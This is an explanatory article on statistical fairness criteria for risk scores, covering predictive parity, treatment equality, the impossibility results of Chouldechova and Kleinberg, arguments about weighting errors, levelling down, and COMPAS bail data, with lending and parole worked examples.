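Predictive parity requires the share of positive predictions that turn out to be correct to be equal across groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines it for a tool that labels some defendants high risk, where the share of labelled defendants who go on to reoffend must be the same in each group. When repayment is the positive class, the measure compares the share of approved applicants who repay. This share is 92.3% in group A and 96.0% in group B, so the lender does not meet predictive parity. Berk and colleagues have a stricter criterion, "conditional use accuracy equality", which also requires the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted to be equal across groups.

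Chouldechova notes that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity, although the two measures look similar. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.82, and the approved applicants all score 0.95 in one group and 0.85 in the other. If the scores are accurate probabilities of repayment, 5% of approved applicants will default in the first group and 15% in the second. The lender has treated people with the same score alike, but the default rates differ because approved applicants in the first group score further above the threshold.

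Treatment equality, which Berk and colleagues introduced, requires the ratio of wrong refusals to wrong approvals to be the same in each group. The lender makes 80/60 ≈ 1.33 wrong refusals for each wrong approval in A, and 120/20 = 6 in B. Berk and colleagues read such ratios as a sign of how much weight a tool gives each kind of mistake.

That reading needs care because the ratio also depends on the base rate. In a made-up example from Berk and colleagues, 1,000 women leave prison on parole and half succeed. The tool wrongly predicts failure for 200 of the successes and success for 200 of the failures, so both error rates are 40% and the ratio is 1. Among 1,500 men, 500 succeed and 1,000 fail. The tool has the same 40% error rates for them, but it makes 200 wrong predictions of failure and 400 wrong predictions of success, so the ratio is 0.5. Equalized odds holds and treatment equality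 fails, only because a larger share of the men fail. Berk and colleagues then adjust the men's results until the ratio is 1 again, which lowers the rate of wrong predictions of success to 20% for men while it stays at 40% for women.

*The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) places treatment equality in the "separation" family, whose main condition is that decisions are unrelated to group among people with the same actual result. The parole example suggests that treatment equality does not belong there, since the tool meets that condition exactly but fails treatment equality. The ratio also does not reflect how many mistakes there are. A group with 8 wrong refusals and 6 wrong approvals has the same ratio as one with 80 and 60.

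### The benefit score

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, put both kinds of mistake on one scale. With approval and repayment coded as 1, each person gets a benefit score:

benefit = decision − actual result + 1

The benefit of a decision is its signed error plus 1, so a wrong refusal scores 0, a correct decision 1 and a wrong approval 2. The formula adds 1 because many measures of inequality cannot handle negative numbers. A group's mean benefit is therefore its mean signed error plus 1. In the example, the mean benefit is 0.98 for A and 0.90 for B.

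The mean benefit also equals one plus the approval rate minus the base rate. For B, that is 1 + 0.50 − 0.60 = 0.90. Like any average of signed errors, the mean benefit would not change if the lender made 100 more wrong refusals and 100 more wrong approvals in B.

Speicher and colleagues deal with this by measuring how unequally the benefits fall on individuals. They borrow a family of formulas from research on income inequality, the generalized entropy indices. The version in their experiments is:

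inequality = ½ × (mean of squared benefits ÷ square of mean benefit − 1)

The index is zero if everyone has the same benefit, and it splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. For the 2,000 applicants in the example, the total is 0.077, and the part between groups is 0.0009, or about 1%. Speicher and colleagues argue from this kind of result that a team that works only on gaps between groups may leave most of the unfairness in place, and they prove that this can increase the total. The example also points to a weakness in the index, which barely reflects the fact that the lender wrongly refuses B's repayers at twice the rate of A's.

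Speicher and colleagues acknowledge that the values 0, 1 and 2 are a choice. These values treat the wrongly approved person as benefiting the most, which is more fitting for a defendant released by a judge than for a borrower who takes on a loan they cannot repay.

### Chouldechova's identity

The criteria conflict because the four rates depend on each other. Chouldechova found a short equation that links them to the base rate.

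Let *b* be a group's base rate and *d* the share of defaulters among approved applicants. As a fraction of all applicants, the lender approves *b* × (1 − wrong refusal rate) who repay and (1 − *b*) × (wrong approval rate) who default. Among approved applicants, the ratio of defaulters to repayers is *d*/(1 − *d*). Setting the ratio of those two fractions equal to it and rearranging gives:

wrong approval rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *d*/(1 − *d*) × (1 − wrong refusal rate)

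For group A, this is 4 × (60/720) × 0.9 = 0.30. For group B, it is 1.5 × (20/480) × 0.8 = 0.05. Both match the table.

Chouldechova's published version codes reoffending as 1, so it has the wrong refusal rate on the left and describes the people whom a tool labels high risk. In lending terms, with *s* as the share of repayers among the refused, it is:

wrong refusal rate = (1 − *b*)/*b* × *s*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − wrong approval rate)

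This gives 0.25 × (80/140) × 0.7 = 0.10 for A and 0.67 × (120/380) × 0.95 = 0.20 for B.

Suppose that in both groups 5% of approved applicants default and the wrong refusal rate is 10%. The only term in the first equation that still differs between the groups is *b*/(1 − *b*), the odds of repayment, which are 4 in A and 1.5 in B. The wrong approval rate must therefore be 18.9% in A and 7.1% in B. No change to the model can remove this difference while the base rates and the other two rates stay at these values. Chouldechova used the same reasoning to explain how COMPAS could satisfy predictive parity and still have unequal error rates.

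Summaries of the result usually say that three rates (the two error rates and one predictive value) cannot all be equal unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it that way. This is slightly too strong. A lender that made no wrong approvals at all and wrongly refused 10% of repayers in each group would have equal values on all three, despite its mistakes. Its refusals would give it away: 80 of 280 refused applicants in A would have repaid (29%), compared with 60 of 460 in B (13%). If all four rates have to match, the second equation closes the gap, and the lender must make no mistakes. (A lender that got every single case wrong would also pass.)

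*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* illustrates the conflict with 20,000 simulated people in two equally sized groups, whose base rates are 50% and 30%. The score is calibrated, but at any threshold applied to both groups, the group with the higher base rate has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. Lowering the other group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, matching the first group's, and lowers its false negative rate to 26.6%. However, two people with the same score can then get different decisions because they belong to different groups.

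### The same conflict in scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result that needs no threshold. It concerns three conditions. The first is strict calibration, which means, for example, that 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 have the predicted outcome. The other two are balance among repayers and balance among defaulters.

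Their proof fits the lending example neatly. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of repayers in it. Let *x* be the average score of defaulters and *y* the average score of repayers. Then:

Group A: 200*x* + 800*y* = 800, so *x* = 4(1 − *y*)

Group B: 400*x* + 600*y* = 600, so *x* = 1.5(1 − *y*)

Balance requires *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. The only solution is *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, so every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and perfect prediction would no longer be the only solution.

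When base rates differ, an imperfect score must fail at least one of the three conditions. If the score is calibrated and repayers average 0.85 in both groups, defaulters must average 0.60 in A and 0.225 in B. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

A lender might require only calibration and balance among repayers, which is the equivalent of equal opportunity for scores. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, showed that this is sometimes possible but can require making one group's scores less accurate. Suppose calibrated scores average 0.90 for repayers in A and 0.85 for repayers in B, and the lender cannot improve its predictions for B. Their method picks applicants from A at random and replaces their scores with the group's base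 rate, 0.80. Doing this to half of A lowers the average score of its repayers to 0.85 and raises that of its defaulters from 0.40 to 0.60, without benefiting anyone in B.

Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other calibrated solution does better. They still call their method unsatisfactory, because few hospitals or courts would accept withholding information about randomly chosen people. The method may also be impossible to apply. Any calibrated score gives A's repayers an average of at least 0.80, so if B's repayers averaged 0.75, no calibrated score for A could match them. They advise choosing either calibration or equal error rates.

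### Combinations that remain possible

These theorems do not rule out every combination. In *Maximal fairness*, Defrance and De Bie (2023) examined seven criteria: equal approval rates, equal accuracy, treatment equality and equality on each of the four rates in the table. They counted a combination as possible only if it left the decision-maker real freedom across a range of unequal base rates, and every pair met this condition. They found 12 combinations that could not be extended with another criterion, each with at most three criteria.

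*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) showed that calibrated scores can also produce decisions with equal error rates. This is possible if the scores have to be calibrated and the decisions have to have equal error rates, rather than one output having to meet both requirements. Suppose a lender could reduce both error rates to 10% in each of two groups, A and B. In A, 97.3% of approved applicants and 30.8% of refused applicants would repay. In B, 93.1% and 14.3% would. The lender can then use the repayment percentage for each applicant's group and decision as that applicant's score. These scores are calibrated, and a single threshold of 0.82 for both groups reproduces the decisions with their equal error rates.

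This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem because the scores are not balanced. Repayers' average score is 0.91 in A and 0.85 in B. The share of approved applicants who repay still differs between A and B, as Chouldechova's identity requires.

The approach needs accurate predictions. At a threshold of 0.82, at least 82% of approved applicants and fewer than 82% of refused applicants in each group must be people who would repay. The random adjustment described earlier, which gave the lender equal error rates of 15% and 28%, narrowly misses this requirement because only 81.8% of the people it approves in group B would repay. Reich and Vijaykumar found enough accuracy in the COMPAS data to remove the gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. Their result weakens the common claim that a calibrated tool must produce unequal error rates, though a lender that reduces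 its scores to a few values loses information about individual applicants.

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) questions the assumption that base rates are fixed. People may behave differently if the consequences of a decision change, for example because a fine or benefit becomes larger. In the paper's mathematical model, an institution first equalizes the error rates by making some decisions at random. It then adjusts the consequences for each group until both groups behave alike. Once base rates are equal, the conflict disappears and the two groups can have identical confusion matrices. But people in different groups may then face different penalties or rewards after the same decision, although Penn and Patty identify cases where the same consequences work for everyone.

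Even if a model meets a team's chosen criteria, the team can expect somebody to find another one that it fails. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that if the data of two groups differ at all, no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair, even when the base rates are equal. In their proof, the average of almost any function of people's data counts as a possible criterion, however little it has to do with anyone's idea of fairness. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to treat meeting a list of criteria as proof of fairness, but a weaker reason to worry about any particular criterion missing from the list.

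## Arguments for and against treating one direction of error as worse

A fairness measure that counts wrong refusals apart from wrong approvals needs a justification. The usual one has four premises:

1. A wrong refusal denies a benefit to someone who would have done well.
2. A wrong approval harms the approved person less than a wrong refusal harms the refused one.
3. A higher wrong refusal rate in one group than in another is unfair in itself.
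4. The institution should therefore close the gap.

Premises 1 and 2 are about how bad each mistake is for the person who suffers it. Premises 3 and 4 compare groups, so they need separate arguments. Someone can believe that jailing a harmless defendant is a grave wrong and still deny that unequal rates of this wrong show unfairness between groups.

### Premise 1: the harm of a wrong refusal

The first premise is close to true by definition if approval really is a benefit, but it may not cover everyone harmed by a refusal. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) defines two ways to measure the harm refusals do to applicants. One assigns the same harm to every refused applicant, and the other counts only those who would have repaid. Requiring equal harm across groups gives demographic parity under the first measure and a variant of equal opportunity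 under the second. A team that measures only wrong refusals therefore assumes that refusing a future defaulter does that person no harm worth counting.

Counting only wrong refusals as harmful is easy to defend for loans but much harder for bail, since jail can make someone lose a job whatever they would have done outside. In *Fairness in machine learning*, the philosopher Robert Long (2020) thinks it plausible that pretrial detention violates people's rights even when the prediction is correct. The wrong refusal rate measures only part of the harm of detention because it leaves out people who were detained on a correct prediction.

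The phrase "would have done well" also assumes one set of terms, since a borrower might repay a loan at one interest rate and default at another.

### Premise 2: when approval does more harm

Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) state the second premise explicitly for credit cards in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*. They hold that giving credit to people who may not repay does less social harm than denying it to people who deserve it, particularly in poorer households. They offer no data on how default affects those households.

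Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a model that includes that harm. In their lending example, a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score and a default lowers it. An applicant with repayment chance *p* can expect this change if the lender approves:

expected change in score = *p* × (gain from repaying) − (1 − *p*) × (loss from defaulting)

A refusal changes nothing in the model, since a denied application has little effect on a real credit score compared with a default.

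Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting removes 150. An applicant who would have repaid but is refused misses out on 75 points, while one who is approved and then defaults loses 150. On this measure, wrongful approval harms the applicant more than wrongful refusal does, which is the reverse of premise 2.

In the same model, if a repayer gains *R* from the loan and a defaulter loses *L*, the loan leaves an applicant better off on average only when *p* is above *L*/(*L* + *R*). With a gain of 75 and a loss of 150, that cut-off is two-thirds. Under Premise 2, *L* is smaller than *R*, so the cut-off is below one half. The premise therefore implies that a loan can be good for an applicant who is more likely to default than repay. This might be true of a small credit card balance, but it is hard to believe of a mortgage.

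The break-even lender from the earlier example approves only people whose chance of repaying is at least 82%. Applicants between 67% and 82% would gain on average from a loan, so refusing them does harm. Below 67%, the average applicant is better off without the loan. Liu and colleagues proved that, under a mild assumption, a lender who only maximizes profit never lowers a group's average score. A fairness rule can lower it. For example, group B might have 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 have a 90% chance of repaying, 500 have a 72% chance and 300 have a 20% chance. In group A, the lender approves 80% of all applicants and 90% of those who would repay.

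| Whom the lender approves in B | Share of B's repayers approved | Change in B's average score |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 best applicants (no fairness rule) | 30% | +10.5 |
| The 700 best (equal opportunity with A) | 90% | +16.5 |
| The 700 best and 100 of the rest (demographic parity with A) | 93% | +6.0 |
| Everyone | 100% | −15.0 |

Equal opportunity helps group B here. Demographic parity also raises B's average score, but by less than lending with no fairness rule would, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. Approving everyone causes what they call active harm. With other numbers, either criterion can raise B's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, so the table does not show which is better in general. Liu and colleagues also found that fairness rules are less likely to lower the disadvantaged group's average score if the lender has been underestimating that group's ability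 to repay.

A credit score is a narrow measure of how someone's life is going. It leaves out the car or the training course that the loan paid for, and the model includes no harm from being refused. Liu and colleagues show how to add that harm. If being refused were as bad for the applicant as losing 30 points, the cut-off in the example would fall from 67% to 53%. The case for lending gets stronger as refusal gets worse, but which error does more harm still depends on the size of the loan and on what a default does to the borrower.

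In bail, premise 2 is easier to accept as worded, because a wrongly released defendant gets to go home. A wrong release mostly harms others, such as a crime victim or a court that has to deal with a missed hearing. Wrong detentions also harm others, as Long points out, since they can do drastic damage to a defendant's family and community.

Once a decision-maker has assigned numbers to the harms of each error, their relative size determines the decision threshold. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, worked through three rankings of harms for defendants who might reoffend. Every correct decision earned 1 point. When either mistake lost 1 point, the best rule was to detain people whose risk was above 50%. The threshold rose to 85% when a wrong detention lost 10 points, and fell to 15% when a wrong release lost 10. A defendant with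 a 40% risk would be released under the first two rankings and detained under the third. Data on reoffending cannot show which ranking is right. Long adds that simply adding up harms may be the wrong method if needless detention violates a right, because many philosophers deny that rights can be traded against benefits to other people.

If a court decides that wrongful detention is a much worse mistake than wrongful release, it should set a high threshold for detention. That judgment doesn't imply that every group should have the same rate of wrongful detentions, and a court could apply the high threshold to everyone and still have very unequal rates.

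### Premise 3: whether unequal rates are unfair

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, explain that a group's error rates depend on how risk is distributed within the group, as well as on how the institution treats the group's members. The table shows two groups of 1,000 loan applicants. The scores are accurate probabilities of repayment, and the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.82.

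| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800, all scoring 0.95 | 400, all scoring 0.95 |
| Refused | 200, all scoring 0.20 | 600, all scoring 0.70 |
| Would repay | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong refusals | 40 | 420 |
| Wrong refusal rate | 5% | 52.5% |
| Wrong approval rate | 20% | 10% |

The groups have the same base rate and face the same threshold, and a score means the same thing in both. Yet the lender refuses more than half of B's applicants who would repay and only 5% of A's, because many of B's applicants score just below the threshold, where most refused people would have repaid, while nearly all of A's refused applicants are likely to default. To refuse only 5% of B's applicants who would repay, the lender would have to approve about 543 more people from B, of whom about 163 would default.

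A lender who discriminates treats people near the decision threshold differently depending on their group, but an error rate averages over everyone, including people far from the threshold. It is therefore hard to tell whether a gap in error rates comes from discrimination or from different distributions of risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality.

The rate can also fall without anyone being treated better. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) gives the example of police who arrest more innocent people, whom a risk tool then rates as low risk. The false positive rate falls because its denominator, the number of harmless defendants, has grown. In the earlier lending example, the lender wrongly refused 120 of B's 600 repayers. If another 600 very safe applicants from B apply and the lender approves them all, B's wrong refusal rate falls from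 20% to 10%, the same as A's, but the 120 people still have no loan.

A defender of premise 3 has a good reply to the table, because Group B's scores are much less informative than A's. The lender can tell A's repayers from its defaulters fairly well, but for 600 people in B it knows only that about 70% would repay. If the lender could learn more about them, it could approve most of the 420 who would repay. Perhaps it has never collected the records that would help, such as rent payments. In that case B's high wrong refusal rate is evidence of a real injustice, though one in the data rather than the threshold.

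*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), by the philosopher Brian Hedden, avoids that reply with a case in which there is nothing more to learn. Each person stands in one of two rooms, holding a coin with a known bias. An algorithm uses only the coin's bias, not the room, and predicts heads whenever heads is more likely than tails. Suppose that in room A, 12 coins have a 75% chance of heads and 8 have a 12.5% chance, while in room B, 10 coins have a 60% chance and 10 have a 40% chance. On average, 10 coins land heads in each room, and the algorithm wrongly predicts tails for 1 of them in room A and 4 in room B.

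It is hard to see how the algorithm could be unfair to the people in room B. Hedden concludes that equal error rates are not necessary for fairness. He also rules out the other statistical criteria he considers, except calibration within groups, which the algorithm satisfies because its scores always match the true chances.

The argument refutes premise 3 as worded, because a gap that can exist without any unfairness isn't unfair in itself. It has less bearing on real scores, because no bank can read an applicant's chance of repaying off a label, and the dispute is often about why scores are vague for one group.

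Long makes a more direct case for calibration. Suppose a risk score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants, and judges detain everyone who scores 8. A Black defendant with that score has a 40% chance of being wrongly detained, compared with 20% for a white defendant. The effect is the same as openly using a lower risk threshold for Black defendants, which treats their wrongful detention as less serious. A Black defendant harmed this way can reasonably wish the court had treated them as it treats white defendants.

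Long argues that unequal error rates do not support the same complaint. He imagines a course with two sections. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In both sections, 80% of the Bs the grader gives are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserved an A | 2 | 4 |
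| Share of A papers that got a B | 10% | 40% |

A student in section 2 whose A paper got a B complains of having been four times as likely to get the wrong grade as a student with an A paper in section 1. Long replies that the student has no reason to prefer section 1, because the same grader would have read the paper by the same standard, and a B has the same 20% chance of being wrong there. If the grader were slightly harsher in section 1 and gave 12 Bs, 3 of them wrong, the student would be better off in section 2, even though the error rate for A papers would still be higher there (40% against 15%). Long concludes that if a higher error rate gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group's treatment, it gives nobody grounds to complain about the procedure.

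The figures in the example imply that an A is correct 90% of the time in section 1 and only 60% of the time in section 2, so the grades as a whole are not equally reliable. The 20% is the risk of error for a student who already has a B, but students who know they wrote an A paper and are waiting for their grade face a 10% risk in one section and a 40% risk in the other.

Long would answer that the grader doesn't know which papers deserve an A and can be fair only given what a grader can know. The disagreement is about whose information should count. If the grader reads papers without knowing the section, moving a paper to the other section would not change its grade, and the complaint fails. But if the good papers in section 2 use a style that the grader tends to misread, the student has a valid complaint, and the 40% would be the first sign of the misreading.

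Long's second argument is that requiring equal error rates leads to strange recommendations. Suppose a city uses the COMPAS scores from Florida to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants there have a higher recorded rate of rearrest, so equalizing false positive rates would mean they need a higher score to get the money.

In this case, a false positive is a wrong approval, where someone who is not at risk gets money. A team that cared about wrong refusals would look instead at people who scored too low for the grant but were later rearrested. Among defendants who were rearrested, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants scored below the cut-off that ProPublica's journalists used. Closing this gap would also mean a higher threshold for Black defendants or a lower one for white defendants, so the objection applies to the wrong refusal rate too. However,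 lowering the threshold for white defendants would take nothing from Black defendants if the city had enough money.

Long suggests that equal error rates seem fair because they are fair when everyone is known to qualify. If 150 people all qualify for a trip with only 120 places, each should have the same 20% chance of missing out. A lender or a judge, however, doesn't know who qualifies. Long still allows that a high error rate can matter indirectly. A community may suffer more from each wrong detention when many of its harmless members are in jail, and outsiders may draw hostile conclusions from the numbers. Detention may also be worse for Black defendants in general, and that greater harm could justify a higher threshold for them even if the base rates were equal.

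The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives the best-known defence of error rates in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that calibration concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, because it ensures that a score means the same thing for everyone, while fairness is mostly about what the judge then does. She therefore proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, as treatment equality does. If a court jails four harmless Black defendants for each dangerous Black defendant it releases, but only one harmless white defendant for each dangerous white defendant it releases, it seems to value Black defendants' freedom less.

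Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfair in themselves. This claim is weaker than premise 3 and easier to defend. The suspicion can still be mistaken. In the table with one threshold and two distributions of risk, the lender makes 1 wrong refusal for each wrong approval in A and 21 in B, even though it weighs each kind of mistake the same in both groups. The ratio also varies with the base rate, as in Berk and colleagues' parole example. Where the scores and thresholds are available, comparing them directly is a better way to find out how an institution weighs its mistakes.

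The ratio is still useful when an outsider can see only decisions and results. Hellman also argues that more accurate predictions would reduce the unfairness. This fits the table, where the problem was that the lender knew too little about B's applicants. Premise 3 is therefore too strong, but a large gap in wrong refusal rates is a good reason to check for unequal thresholds, miscalibrated scores and poor data.

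### Premise 4: closing the gap

Someone who fully accepts premise 3 still has to say how the gap should close. In the earlier lending example, one way was to refuse 80 more repayers in A, which helped nobody in B. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and object to it when the loss to the better-off group does nothing to produce a gain for the other. If a bank has only a fixed sum to lend, lending more to B may require lending less to A, in which case their objection would not apply.

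Critics argue that levelling down, which narrows the gap between groups by making one worse off, harms people for no reason, shows a lack of concern for everyone affected, and misses a chance to help disadvantaged groups. It occurs because most fairness methods measure only the difference between groups, so a method that makes one group worse off can score as well as one that makes the other better off. Sometimes both groups end up worse off. In an experiment on artificial data in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019), a rule meant to equalize false discovery rates (the share of positive predictions that are wrong) raised them in both groups.

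Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead. A regulator could require a lender to approve at least 90% of repayers in every group. In the example, the lender would have to raise B's rate from 80% to 90% but would not have to change A's. If the lender later found a way to approve 95% of A's repayers, it could do so without breaking this rule, though it would break a rule that required equal rates.

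Wu and colleagues suggest a tolerance, for example allowing error rates to differ by up to 5% between groups. That is more practical than exact equality, but a lender could still comply by treating the better-off group worse. (Their proposal is about false negative rates, but the formula they print for them gives the false positive rate, which is the opposite mistake.)

Whether a lender raises one group or lowers another also affects what fairness costs the lender. In the model from Valdrighi and colleagues, a lender uses today's data to choose how much weight to give fairness, then faces the same population after its decisions have changed people's scores. They compare two kinds of fairness. A Rawlsian lender (after the philosopher John Rawls) tries to reduce the burden on the worse-off group, which in this model never lowers any group's approval rate. An egalitarian lender tries to shrink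 the gap between groups, and may do so by approving fewer people in the better-off group.

They proved that giving fairness more weight can eventually leave both sides better off. For the Rawlsian lender, the main condition is that applicants from the disadvantaged group who are right at the lender's break-even point cost it less in future if it approves them now than if it refuses them. The egalitarian lender's gains on the disadvantaged group must also outweigh its losses on the other. On credit score data, Valdrighi and colleagues found that giving fairness only a little weight was worse for both sides than giving it more, provided that refusals cost the lender nothing.

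Their results also show that a lender whose costs depend on how accurately it classifies applicants can gain when the applicants' prospects get worse, because people who are almost certain to default are easy to classify. So a benefit to such a lender is not evidence that the applicants are better off.

### Parity rules that hurt the group they are meant to help

Baumann and colleagues studied what happens when a decision-maker must equalize errors as a share of predictions. They trained their own model on the COMPAS data to estimate each defendant's risk of reoffending. In the data, 49% of non-Caucasian defendants and 40% of Caucasian defendants reoffended. They then looked for the best thresholds under the three rankings of harm described above, first with no fairness rule and then with one. The rule required the groups to have the same share of reoffenders, either among detained people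 (parity of predictive value) or among released people (parity of false omissions).

| Costlier mistake | Threshold with no rule | Parity of predictive value: Caucasian / non-Caucasian | Parity of false omissions: Caucasian / non-Caucasian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.49 | 0.57 / 0.47 |
| Wrong detention | 0.85 | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.62 |
| Wrong release | 0.15 | 0.27 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.15 |

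In four of the six cases, the fairness rule lowered the threshold for non-Caucasian defendants, so more of them would be detained. In the other two, the threshold stayed the same to two decimal places. In one of the most severe cases, where wrongful release is treated as the worse error, parity of predictive value requires detaining nearly every non-Caucasian defendant, including people with a 6% risk, while releasing Caucasian defendants with a 26% risk.

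With a single risk threshold of 0.15 for both groups, 50% of detained non-Caucasian defendants would reoffend, compared with 42% of detained Caucasian defendants. To equalize these rates, a court has to detain more low-risk non-Caucasian defendants and fewer low-risk Caucasian defendants.

In lending, requiring parity of predictive value can make a bank refuse its best applicants. In an artificial example from Baumann and colleagues, a repaid loan earns 7 and a default loses 3, so the bank would normally approve anyone with a repayment chance above 30%. The group with the higher base rate of repayment is a tenth the size of the other. Under parity, the bank approves everyone in the small group with a repayment chance up to 84% and refuses everyone above that, because refusing the safest borrowers lowers the group's repayment rate at the least cost to the bank. When the groups are the same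 size, the disadvantaged group has to meet a threshold of 44%, compared with 8% for the advantaged group. In his thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) questions whether rules that leave some subgroups much worse off are appropriate at all.

These results are a strong objection to parity rules for predictions, but not to equalizing wrong refusal rates. Those rates are usually higher in the group with more recorded reoffending, so a court would equalize them by raising that group's threshold or lowering the other's.

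### Whether closing the gap costs public safety

The remaining objection is that equalizing wrong refusals in criminal justice means releasing more people who will commit crimes. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues that this effect is smaller than it seems, because the usual way of measuring it relies on biased arrest data.

One study began with 60,789 COMPAS records and used weighting, matching and a machine-learning method called a causal forest to compare Black people with otherwise similar people of other races. Black people's risk scores were 12% to 19% higher. An ordinary regression model trained on the records increased the disparity. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as white people to be rated high-risk in the records, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions.

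To reduce the disparity, they used Fairlearn to produce a range of models and picked one close to demographic parity between Black people and others, then did the same for equalized odds. They checked the ratings against records of who was rearrested within two years. The table counts a high-risk rating as a refusal, and its last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Wrong refusals: Black (of 359) | Wrong refusals: others (of 444) | Wrong approvals: Black (of 262) | Wrong approvals: others (of 179) | Correct ratings |
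|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, first exercise | 63 | 27 | 107 | 124 | 74% |
| Demographic parity | 2 | 1 | 250 | 171 | 66% |
| Standard, second exercise | 96 | 45 | 62 | 89 | 77% |
| Equalized odds | 27 | 12 | 133 | 128 | 76% |

(The article calls the wrong refusals "false negatives" in its results, because it codes low risk as positive there. An earlier part of the article uses the opposite coding.)

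Neither fairness rule levelled down for defendants, since wrong refusals fell in both groups. But the demographic parity model achieved this by rating about 98% of defendants as low risk, and a court could do almost as well without a model by releasing everyone. The change led to 87 fewer wrong refusals and 190 more wrong approvals, so it is worth making only if one wrong refusal is at least 2.2 times as bad as one wrong approval.

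The equalized odds model is better evidence for the article's thesis, although Cofone and Khern-am-nuai give it less space. It made 102 fewer wrong refusals and 110 more wrong approvals, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The wrong refusal rate fell from 27% to 8% for Black defendants and from 10% to 3% for others, which narrowed the gap from 17 percentage points to 5. But among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were still nearly three times as likely as others to be rated high-risk, possibly because the model was trained on COMPAS ratings and not on rearrests.

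Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then question whether the extra wrong approvals are mistakes. Judges mainly want to know whether someone will commit a violent crime, but the records show whether police arrested the person again. Police arrest Black people more readily for some offenses. By one estimate in the article, Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but about 12.5% of people who use illegal drugs. Some people who count as wrong approvals may therefore have done nothing dangerous, or nothing that would have gotten a white person arrested. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that a fairness rule that offsets the bias in arrests makes the model less accurate at predicting rearrest, but not less accurate at predicting crime.

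The strength of this argument depends on how many of the rearrested defendants had committed a new offense, which nobody knows. The demographic parity model gave low-risk ratings to 143 additional Black defendants whom police rearrested. If half of them had committed no new offense, the rule would prevent about 159 wrong refusals and add about 119 wrong approvals, so it would look worthwhile even to someone who thought the two mistakes equally bad. If nearly all of them had committed an offense, the original figures would stand. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a fairness rule could correct too much or too little, and they say that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist. Racial bias in arrests also does little to explain the 47 additional wrong approvals among other defendants.

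Their article also describes an earlier study of US mortgage applications by Zou and Khern-am-nuai. In that study, a fairness rule raised the number of approved Black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494 and the number of approved applicants from other groups from 148,611 to 157,679. The false positive rate increased by 362%, but the model was predicting lenders' past decisions, so a false positive was an application that the model approved and a lender had turned down. The data do not show how many of the additional borrowers would have repaid, which, by the reasoning of Liu and colleagues, determines whether approval would have benefited them.

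## Bail and release from custody

When a court uses a risk score to decide who stays in jail before trial, overpredicted risk is the error that defendants themselves pay for. (Measured by the good result, it is underprediction.)

How an inflated risk score affects a defendant depends on how the court uses it. In Fort Lauderdale, Florida, risk scores helped to set bond amounts, as Angwin, Larson and colleagues reported in *Machine Bias* (2016). The same inflated score could cost one defendant money and keep another, who had none, in jail.

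Their article opens with two people whose risk scores turned out to be wrong in opposite directions. Brisha Borden, 18, and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, worth $80 together, and dropped them when a woman shouted. Vernon Prater, 41, who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. On a scale where 10 is the highest risk, Borden scored 8 and Prater scored 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics. Borden is Black and Prater is white. Two cases are too few to judge a tool, but the journalists had also collected records on thousands of other people.

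### ProPublica's study of COMPAS

Northpointe, a company now called Equivant, made the COMPAS scores. When ProPublica began its study, there was little independent research on risk assessment tools like COMPAS. Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 of these tools in 2013 and found that most had been validated in only one or two US studies, often by their own developers.

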